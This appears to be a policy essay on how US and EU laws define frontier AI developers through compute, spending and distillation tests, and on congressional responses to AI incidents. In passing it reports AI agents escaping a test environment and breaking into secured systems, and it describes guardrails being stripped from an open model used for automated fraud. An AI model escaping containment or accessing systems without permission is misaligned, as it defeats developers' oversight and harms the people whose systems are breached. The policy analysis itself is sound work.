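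This line would have applied to real models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its design differs from an ordinary language model, so the formula from earlier gives only a rough figure:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 22 times the biological threshold and about 1/45 of the general one. The model's developers published its weights, having left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. That precaution has to be taken before release, and a reporting duty during training is one of the few ways a government can ask about it in time. The case for a compute threshold is therefore much stronger for biological models than for deepfakes, because a government can still learn about a capable biological model before the public has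 it, whereas face-swapping tools were public before anyone wrote a threshold.

The order's biological category would probably have missed MegaSyn, the drug-design tool mentioned earlier, because it didn't work with sequences and its training compute was almost certainly tiny. The category would also miss a general chatbot that coaches someone through a laboratory procedure, because the chatbot isn't trained mainly on biological data. Renting the chips for 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000 in 2024. If the price halves every two years, it will be about $35,000 in 2026, so a growing number of university groups will cross the threshold. For them a short report would be a minor cost, but a full audit could end the project.

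A better trigger would probably combine the compute threshold with a test of the training data, so that the law would also cover models trained at any scale on data about listed dangerous pathogens or toxins. These triggers don't have to prevent every harm on their own. Puri points out that a model can design a virus but can't make one, and he suggests protecting the materials and datasets that attackers would need. A company that synthesises DNA to order can check what a customer has asked for, whatever model designed the sequence.

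The EU also uses 10^23, but as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply it to models that generate text, or images or video from text. Llama 3.1 8B used about seven times that much training compute, and the first Stable Diffusion used slightly less than the threshold. Crossing it brings basic duties such as documentation, with exemptions for open-source releases, but does not indicate that a model is dangerous. A drafter who copied the figure from one law to the other would therefore get a very different result.

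A similar compute threshold for face or voice models would have to be impractically low. Training DeepNude's model took at most about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which would have cost about $560 to rent at the 2024 price, and many student projects use more.

### Which trigger fits which harm

| Harm | Best-fitting trigger | Who carries the duty | If an open model runs at home | Compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
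| Fraud with a fake face or voice | A large or unusual payment; supplying tools with reason to know that scammers use them | Banks and employers; sellers of the tools | Payment checks still work | None |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes of adults | Publishing or threatening to publish; receiving a valid removal request | The publisher; the platform | Works once the image is online | None |
| Nudify apps and websites | Supplying a product made for this, or one without adequate safeguards | The provider, with pressure on app stores | Doesn't affect private copies | None |
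| AI-generated child abuse images | Making, possessing or supplying a generator adapted for them | Anyone, including home users; hosts after notice | Works if police find the device | None |
| Planning an attack with a chatbot | Preparing the attack; identifying a credible threat among users | The plotter; the company running the chatbot | Only the criminal law on the plotter applies | None |
| Malware or agents that call a model | Breaking into a computer; running a model for others | The attacker; the hosting service | Only the law on the attacker applies | None for the incident, though the frontier threshold covers developers who first reach a new hacking ability |
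| Designing pathogens or toxins | Training on dangerous data; ordering the materials | The developer; suppliers such as DNA-synthesis companies | Developer duties must apply before release; supplier checks still work | About 10^23 FLOP for sequence models, alongside a data test |

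## Writing both kinds of trigger into one law

Pairing harms with triggers in this way gives a drafter two sets of rules, one for acts such as publishing a sexual deepfake and one for frontier developers. Congress could pass them as separate laws, the safest way to keep either from damaging the other. But a bill that moves after a scandal tends to pick up whatever its sponsors have already drafted, so a drafter may need to know how to put both in one text.

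### One coverage test, or one for each duty

A combined law can't use a single definition of a covered model for every duty, as the simplest laws do. If the definition starts at 10^26 FLOP, a ban on publishing deepfakes will apply to almost nobody who makes them. Lowering it enough to include DeepNude's model would require students who train small models to write plans for preventing mass casualties.

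The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, attaches a separate test to each group of duties:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A developer that has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past 36 months must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the department, and send it a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
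- At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the developer must also retain a licensed outside organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether its safety measures are adequate.

Emergency orders can apply to any developer on the list, including the smallest.

If audits and reporting have separate tests, a mistake in one number does less damage. If Congress sets the audit test too high, a mid-sized lab won't be audited but will still have to report a model that gets out of its control. Congress could also lower the compute threshold for reporting alone, since a report costs a developer far less than an audit. Rules on acts can go in a separate part of the law with their own definitions, and most of them don't need to define a model.

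### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

Two hypothetical labs show how much depends on one word. Lab A spends $2.5 billion a year on AI and earns $900 million, but its best model took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train because the lab relies on heavy inference and clever training methods. Lab B earned $5 million and spent $200 million last year, and has just published the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

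The second test in the table comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that argues for regulating companies instead of models.

| Test | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Covered |
| Over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Covered | Missed |
| Over 10^26 FLOP **and** over $500 million revenue (stricter state duties) | Missed | Missed |
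| Over 10^26 FLOP **and** $50 million revenue **and** $1 billion spending (FRONTIER Act's middle tier) | Missed | Missed |
| Over 10^26 FLOP **or** over $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered |

Legislators join the tests with "and" to protect small companies, which makes sense for expensive duties such as audits. Lab B would still have basic reporting duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which may be about right for a company of its size. Lab A is the bigger problem because it could have one of the most capable models in the world without having to report incidents to anyone. Joining the tests with "or" for basic duties, and with "and" only for expensive ones, would cover both labs without requiring audits of Lab B.

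Making the tests alternatives also means changing a definition. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on any kind of AI development. This causes no problem as long as a developer must also pass 10^26 FLOP, but if either test were enough, a carmaker that spent $1 billion over three years on driver-assistance software would become a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause avoids this by counting only work on models trained on broad data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

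Adding a cost test to a compute threshold can make the threshold rise over time. The final version of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, and New York's original RAISE Act each required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing. Because a training run had to meet both tests, the higher one set the threshold. Like the Kill Switch Act's dollar test, the $100 million test rises in FLOP terms as computing gets cheaper. At the doubling rate used earlier, $100 million will buy about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and over 10^27 in 2030, so the 10^26 test would have no effect. A legislature may want a rising threshold, but it should choose one deliberately. Dean Ball noticed the rise in 2024 in his newsletter (Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*) and didn't object, since he thought fixed thresholds would cover too many start-ups.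 New York dropped the cost test in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Whose compute counts when someone changes a model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for its own reinforcement learning. The resulting model has had 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, and it isn't obvious who, if anyone, is its frontier developer.

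California's law, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, counts the computing used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The original developer used 8 × 10^25 operations and the company used 4 × 10^25, so the combined total makes the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and neither of them did so alone. On the most natural reading, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same counting rule.

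The FRONTIER Act copies the counting rule but leaves out the phrase about what the person has used. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold. A regulator could argue that this quantity includes the first developer's training run. That reading would cover the company in the example, but it would also cover a hobbyist who spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which the sponsors almost certainly didn't intend.

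Lawyers' advice on New York's law is vaguer for companies that change models than for those that only use them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Cooley tells companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

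Under the EU rule mentioned earlier, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 8 × 10^25 is about 2.7 × 10^25, so the company in the example would be a provider and the hobbyist wouldn't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the new provider has duties only for the change. The rule applies only to modifications by anyone other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when the original provider trains its model further, the result is still the same model, so a company can't escape its duties by renaming an update.

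Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it, their threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the actual training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the fallback is 3.3 × 10^24. The fallback is about four times lower, which gives modifiers a reason to find out the original figure.

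A proportional limit of one third has two weaknesses. The allowance grows with the original model, so an outsider could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model of 3 × 10^26 without becoming its provider. Ten companies in a row could also each add a fifth of the original compute, tripling the total, without any of them passing a third. A fixed number avoids the first problem. SB 1047 set its fine-tuning limit at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to a third of the American threshold of 10^26, so the two methods nearly agree for a model of that size.

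Neither method covers guardrail removal, which takes almost no compute. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover every hospital and newspaper that adapts a model to its own work.

### Distillation clauses

A distilled model gains ability from a larger one, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. New York's legislature tried to address this in the earlier RAISE text on the New York State Senate's site. That text's definition of a frontier model covered models that passed the 10^26 and $100 million tests, and models made by distilling one of those at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation provision.

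The clause had several gaps. At the 2024 price, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times what it took to train Llama 3.1 8B, so a distilled model of that size would have cost too little to be covered. The source model had to pass the compute and cost tests itself, so a model distilled from a distilled model was exempt too. The New York State Senate's definition of distillation covered only a "supervised learning technique" that gave the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities". A lab that used the larger model only to score the smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that this wasn't distillation.

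Distillation would also have been difficult to prove. When an outsider distils a closed model by sending it millions of questions, most of the evidence is in the records of the company that owns the model, and the outsider has no reason to admit the copying.

The FRONTIER Act mentions distillation only in its rules on emergency orders. The wording there is much broader, with no minimum cost and no requirement that the smaller model be as capable. But it reaches only models developed after the Commerce Department serves the order, so it would not cover a model that a rival finished distilling a week earlier. It also applies to training "in substantial part" on a suspended model's outputs, and a developer who collects text from the web may not know how much of it a chatbot wrote.

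A distillation clause works best on a company's own smaller models, because the company knows exactly how it made them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Current laws don't address such models, even when they cover the company. The FRONTIER Act's safety framework has to cover each frontier model, so a covered company's small model can fall outside it.

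### Who may change the number, and in which direction

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

The Act's criteria could call for a threshold that the Under Secretary has no power to set. They require the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms are the main reason a threshold might need to come down. If tests showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon, the criteria would call for a lower threshold,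 but only Congress could set one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, the rate used earlier, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP when the Act passes would need 10^24 by the first review.

It's also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 in 2028, and a year later a model trained with 5 × 10^26 escapes its developer's control. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, but this repeal would lower a threshold that the Act only lets them increase. A court might allow it, but a drafter can settle the matter by adding a sentence on whether increases can be reversed.

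There is a reasonable case for letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it. Companies could plan without worrying that a sudden drop would bring them under the law, and the agency couldn't extend its own authority to start-ups. That would answer David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's draft better than any promise about how the agency will behave. The drawback is that a regulator who sees dangerous abilities moving to smaller models can only ask Congress to act. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts a way to update the number as part of what makes a threshold acceptable, and its argument rests on changes in technology that can move the right number up or down.

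The EU lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold and designate individual models below it. Designation is the better tool when an ability spreads, because it affects one developer at a time and relies on evidence about that developer's model. An American version could let the agency lower the threshold no further than 10^25 and require it to publish the test results before doing so.

The July text also has a drafting error. It numbers its definitions from (1) to (22), but the definition of a frontier developer and the updating power both cite lettered subsections, such as "subsection (l)", that don't exist. The letters match the numbers by position in the alphabet, so (l) would be (12), and a court would probably work out what Congress meant. The sponsors should still fix these references, because they connect the compute threshold to the rest of the bill.

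### What the entity test adds

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute is hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another. Training runs crash, and engineers restart them from a saved version. A model might one day keep learning while customers use it. Legislators have to decide whether to count the compute used in each case, and states could choose differently. If a model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, plus another tenth of that amount lost in a crash, it would be a frontier model in a state that counted the lost work but not in one that didn't.

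They also argue that much of the risk doesn't come from any single model. Their examples include a developer that fails to guard a valuable training secret, one that hires a saboteur, and one that runs hundreds of small models together on a task. They compare AI companies to banks. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer's actions don't usually make it more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates drugs product by product and many financial firms as firms. Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models, so a legislature wouldn't have to update a company-based test as often.

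Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending weakens, but does not remove, the earlier argument for keeping a compute threshold as well, which was that spending tests rely on old accounts and miss a lab that has just raised its money. Plans are easy to revise and hard to prove, while a training run on thousands of chips leaves bills and power records.

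The money figures now in use look similar and aren't, because they cover different periods:

| Figure | Where | What counts | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million revenue | FRONTIER Act, middle tier | All revenue over 36 months | About $17 million |
| $500 million revenue | California, New York and Illinois, stricter duties | All revenue in the previous calendar year | $500 million |
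| $1 billion spending | FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Any AI development over 36 months | About $333 million |
| $1 billion spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | General-purpose AI research in one year | $1 billion |
| $5 billion revenue | FRONTIER Act, top tier, with $10 billion spending | All revenue over 36 months | About $1.7 billion |

The period also determines how soon a new company's duties begin. Suppose a lab that has already spent $1 billion starts selling in January, at $60 million a month. Its revenue passes $500 million in September, but the stricter state duties don't begin until the next January because they depend on revenue from the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act recalculates on the first of every month, so the lab would pass the revenue test in February. If the Act's first year was over, the lab would then have 90 days to publish its framework.

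Companies might split themselves up to stay under a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts can deal with this, since bank regulators and bankruptcy judges already treat related companies as one, and only a handful of firms are at the frontier. The definition of an affiliate still needs careful wording. California's covers control "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act's covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

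Entity tests miss more among open-weight developers than among closed ones. Revenue is a bad measure of a lab that gives its main product away, and Lab B would fall below a revenue threshold however many people downloaded its model. Non-profits and universities often have too little of either kind of money, and New York exempts accredited universities' academic research. A volunteer project might have no company behind it. In his newsletter, Ball describes decentralised training, in which developers split one run across many sites, and an extreme version in which people lend their home computers, which he thinks unlikely. The EU partly addresses group projects by usually treating the coordinator as the provider. People who strip refusals from a finished model spend almost nothing, so no test based on money will cover them.

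Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their test could be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They mention a second entity test for those developers, limits on possessing powerful models, and heavy spending on defences, but concede that "we do not have any very good answer." Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the problem isn't far off. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold alongside the entity test, since the threshold would at least cover a poorly funded lab that trains a very large model.

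### Drafting errors that would lose the threshold

A legislature could drop the compute threshold deliberately or lose it by accident. A careful reader can usually foresee an accidental loss from the law's text.

One way is to use a single compute threshold for every harm. The same "covered model" definition would appear in the parts of the law on catastrophes and fraud, with a threshold far below 10^25. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^23, but only to mark a model as general-purpose. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and possibly another 126, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Inswapper still falls below it. If the developers of all those models had to write catastrophe plans, they would have good grounds to ask Congress for relief, and the easiest relief would be repeal.

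The same mistake can happen with a definition of AI use. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans from developers and from businesses, except small ones, that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. Rules on acts avoid this when they name a narrow act, such as publishing an intimate image without consent.

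Another error is to copy the definition of harm from the latest incident. The signs are a named technique, such as "voice cloning", or a dollar figure slightly below the loss in the news. A fraud rule of this kind does little damage elsewhere in the law, but it does a lot in the definition of "catastrophic risk", because in the FRONTIER Act that definition controls the safety framework, the audits and the emergency orders. If a redraft replaces the clause about a model "evading control of such developer or a user of such model" with one about impersonation, the compute threshold stays in the law but is no longer connected to loss of control.

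The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no sunset, a clause that ends a law on a set date. Sponsors like sunsets because they win votes from doubters, and a threshold based on fast-changing technology does need revisiting. A required review serves that purpose without ending the duties if Congress is too busy to renew them. The worst combination is a sunset on the federal duties but not on the override of state law, which would leave frontier developers with no safety law once the duties expired.

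The override can also create a gap from the first day. The FRONTIER Act's duties apply to developers of *frontier models*, but its override of state law covers any entity that builds, trains or owns an *AI model*, and bars states from requiring those entities to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". So a state arguably couldn't require the developer of a small model to report a security failure, and the federal law wouldn't require it either. A court might not read the override so broadly, because the provision's heading says "frontier AI" and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan points to the narrower target mentioned earlier. State laws that don't single out AI developers would survive either way.

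The override also creates a problem when combined with the power to raise thresholds. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, developers between 10^26 and 10^27 would lose their federal duties, and states still couldn't impose their own. This would happen without a vote in Congress. Trahan's November outline, which would let stricter state laws survive, might solve both problems, depending on the wording.

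### A coverage clause in plain words

These sentences would need a lawyer's hand before anyone enacted them, but they settle the choices above:

1. A developer is a frontier developer if it has trained, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is also one if it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose models last year, or plan to this year.
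2. A developer counts all the compute it uses to train a model, including reinforcement learning, generating training data and work it repeats after a failure. It adds the compute that another developer used only if its own share is more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. A frontier developer must have a safety plan, and must report loss of control and other serious incidents, for every general-purpose model it trains or uses. This includes small, distilled and unreleased models, and escapes that begin during a test. One plan may cover several models.
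4. Only frontier developers that pass the spending test need yearly outside audits.
5. The regulator reviews the numbers every year. It may raise them and may undo an increase. If it publishes test results that justify the step, it may also lower the compute threshold as far as 10^25 or designate a single smaller model.
6. The rules on publishing intimate deepfakes, checking payments, supplying tools for abuse and hosting models apply to anyone who does those things, whatever model is involved. Nothing in points 1 to 5 limits them.
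7. This law overrides a state duty only where it puts an equivalent duty on the same developer. If the federal duty ends, so does the override.

Lab A and Lab B are both frontier developers under point 1, and only Lab A needs an auditor.

In the Arup fraud, the first five points have no effect if the criminals used inswapper. The payment rule under point 6 applies either way, and the rule against supplying tools to scammers also applies if a seller like Haotian was involved. Even if the fake faces came from a frontier company's model, a $25 million theft would remain under the payment rule, because the fraudsters controlled the model throughout.

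The altered Llama 3.1 8B is a harder case. Meta almost certainly passes the spending test, so its safety plan would have to cover this model, even though the compute threshold is 140 times higher than the compute used to train it. Before release, Meta would have to consider what the model would do once someone removed its refusals. It might well decide that the answers were available elsewhere and publish the weights anyway. Only criminal law would apply to the man who altered the model, and a developer with a tenth of Meta's money could have released the same model without any duty under the first five points. The clause leaves this gap because closing it would mean regulating thousands of small developers to stop an attack that web searches might have helped just as much.

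The Hugging Face breach fits best. OpenAI's estimated spending is several times the $1 billion threshold, so nobody would need to establish how much compute its models took. The law would cover the unreleased model, and the company couldn't claim an exemption because the escape began in a test. OpenAI would have had to report the breach, and its safety plan would have had to say how it contained agents during hacking evaluations. Whether the plan would have kept the agents contained depends on how closely a regulator or auditor checked it before July.

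## Judging whether Congress would keep the compute threshold

Members of Congress will vote on that clause while the incident is still in the news, however carefully a drafter writes it. No federal statute sets duties for AI developers by training compute, so for Congress, keeping the threshold would mean enacting one. Only California, New York and Illinois have enacted such thresholds, and the federal ones exist only in bills.

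A law that responds to a small-model incident could treat the threshold in four ways:

1. Congress keeps it. Developers have duties because they trained a model above a set number of FLOP, and some real models are above it.
2. Congress keeps it without effect. The number is in the statute but no longer decides anything, perhaps because a second test always excludes more developers or because the duties behind it are voluntary.
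3. Congress replaces it with a test of the company's revenue or spending, or of what a model can do.
4. Congress drops it. The law has no test for frontier developers, and it overrides the state laws that do.

A law that only punishes AI fraud and leaves the frontier bills in committee fits none of these, because Congress would not have decided whether to keep the threshold. The state thresholds would stay in force. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million test counts here as keeping the threshold because it is based on the cost of the computing used for one training run.

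### The record before the July breach

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it the next month. The Act responds to sexual deepfakes by regulating their publication and puts no duty on frontier developers. This fits the view that Congress can deal with small models without changing frontier rules, but it's a weak test because Trump had revoked the only federal compute threshold in January 2025, so members had no threshold to keep or drop.

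The EU is a better test, because the AI Act contains the 10^25 compute threshold and EU legislators amended the act in 2026. They added the ban on nudify apps and left the threshold unchanged. But nudify apps harm people one at a time, and few voters would expect rules on systemic risk to prevent that. If a single incident caused a billion dollars in losses, many more might think those rules should have prevented it.

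California has come closest to debating small models directly. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 compute threshold. Its duties were lighter and it added a revenue test for the stricter ones, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind about compute. But his earlier objection did not stop him from accepting the threshold in a law that demanded less of developers.

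The 10^26 reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order is the only American threshold that took effect and then ended. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, and no incident prompted the change. The rule was fragile because a president could end it alone, whereas repealing a statute takes both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote. But a president who dislikes a statute can still leave its regulator without staff, which is a risk for every bill discussed here.

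### The bills that followed the breach

Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Both bills have a compute test, but the sponsors hadn't designed either one in response to the breach. Lieu and Moran's text for the Kill Switch Act predates the disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4. That draft covered companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). In July the sponsors replaced the revenue figure with tiers based on revenue and spending, but every tier still required a frontier model.

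The requests members made because of the breach are more informative. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, which would give covered developers another duty. He also wanted a committee to vote on the bill in September. That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

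Congress still moved slowly. Filing the June draft whole would have sent it to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Science Committee approved its share, mostly research and technology measures, in July. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection, and Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing there and a combined floor vote in December. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

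Two outlines appeared on November 19. Trahan's, which she may advance without Obernolte, would create the federal floor described earlier. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the outline would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with few people involved, and have auditors check it. Those requirements depend on what a company does with its models, so they would still make sense if the compute threshold no longer reflected how capable models are.

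The other outline is for a bill from Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia. They call it the SAFE AI Act, a name Mark Warner's separate proposal also uses. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier laboratories, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) doesn't specify how the bill would decide which laboratories count as frontier. Jacobs says the bill would adapt as the technology changes and that states could go further. Maloy is a Republican, so a federal floor has at least some support in both parties.

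So far, members have responded to a frontier incident by proposing more duties for frontier developers. But OpenAI's models were probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so members had no reason to complain that the threshold had missed them. The breach gives almost no evidence of what members would do if the harm came from a model that anyone could download.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

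Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went furthest towards a capability test. Their bill, introduced on September 23, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that match human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so.

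The bill also has a compute threshold. It would pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

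This is good evidence that legislators would find it hard to do without a compute threshold. A pause that starts the day a law passes has to apply to systems that people can identify that day, but a capability test first needs evaluators, agreed methods and an office to run it. A member of Congress drafting in a hurry after a disaster would have the same problem. The sponsors also chose the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of the usual American one.

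The bill's capability tests could reach much smaller models, depending on the final text. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The Next Web describes self-modification only as a warning sign. According to Crowell & Moring, the definition of superintelligence itself includes several such abilities, such as getting into secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July. An altered 8-billion-parameter model making scam calls deceives humans. Unless the bill limits what "deceive" means, the ban covers that model and many harmless ones.

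The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although current employees of AI companies have endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

### Congress and the White House after the midterms

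Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats in January and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, a respectable number for a bill but far short of a veto-proof majority.

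Trump has given little sign that he would sign binding rules for frontier developers. At the United Nations in September he said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", though he seems to have meant AI in general. His June executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. He did sign the TAKE IT DOWN Act, however, and a law against scammers would place no requirements on the companies he wants to encourage. He is therefore much more likely to sign a fraud bill than one that regulates frontier developers.

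Public opinion gives Republicans in Congress some reason to vote with Democrats. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey doesn't show what kind of regulation they want, and very few of them can have a view on FLOP thresholds.

Several people who will shape the next bills already know the subject. Ted Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, takes a California seat in the House. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides of California chair the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of more than two dozen House members. When an AI system malfunctions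 or is compromised, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what caused it, then brief Congress.

Which committees handle the bills may matter as much as the people involved. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. If those leaders win, a fraud bill and a frontier bill will probably start in different committees. That would help the compute threshold survive, because members angry about a fraud would be amending a bill that has no threshold in it.

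### A hypothetical: a billion-dollar fraud with an altered open-weight model

In this hypothetical example, a criminal group downloads an open-weight model in the summer of 2027 and removes its guardrails. The model has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The group connects it to a voice-cloning program and sets up agents that pose as executives and phone and email the finance staff of several hundred American companies. The agents run unattended over a holiday weekend. Staff send $1.3 billion to accounts that the group controls, and most of it is gone by Tuesday. Police then seize a server with the model file still on it.

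By the formula used earlier, training the model took

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about 41 times below the usual American threshold and four times below the EU's.

This case is much harder for a defender of the threshold than the Arup fraud was. The Arup loss was too small for the FRONTIER Act, and people ran the scheme throughout, so the model's size was only one of several reasons why the Act wouldn't have applied. Here the loss is over $1 billion and the agents stole the money without meaningful human oversight. Lawyers could still argue over whether stolen money is "damage" to property and whether several hundred thefts are one incident. But a member could say on television, with only slight exaggeration, that the bill would have covered this crime if the model had been 41 times bigger. (Under Anthropic's draft the government couldn't have halted the model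 at any size, because fraud isn't one of the listed harms.)

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus would probably produce the first account of what happened, and it would matter whether that account named the model and estimated its compute. Committees would then take over, because a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. House Financial Services and Senate Banking would call in the banks that released the payments, and the two Judiciary committees would look at criminal penalties. House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce oversee the FTC and would also have frontier AI bills available, so they are the most likely to connect the incident to frontier AI regulation.

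Their members would reach first for bills that already exist, all of which would need reintroducing:

| Proposal | Who would have a duty or face a penalty here | Compute test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scam Prevention Act, S. 3495 | Probably the scammers | Probably none |
| June draft's penalties for impersonating officials with AI | Nobody, unless sponsors extended them to company executives | None reported |
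| CLAIM Act and AI Agent Accountability Act | The agents' operators, and perhaps developers, if victims sue | None reported |
| Warner's ban on bypass software | Whoever supplied the tool that removed the guardrails | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody | 10^26 FLOP |
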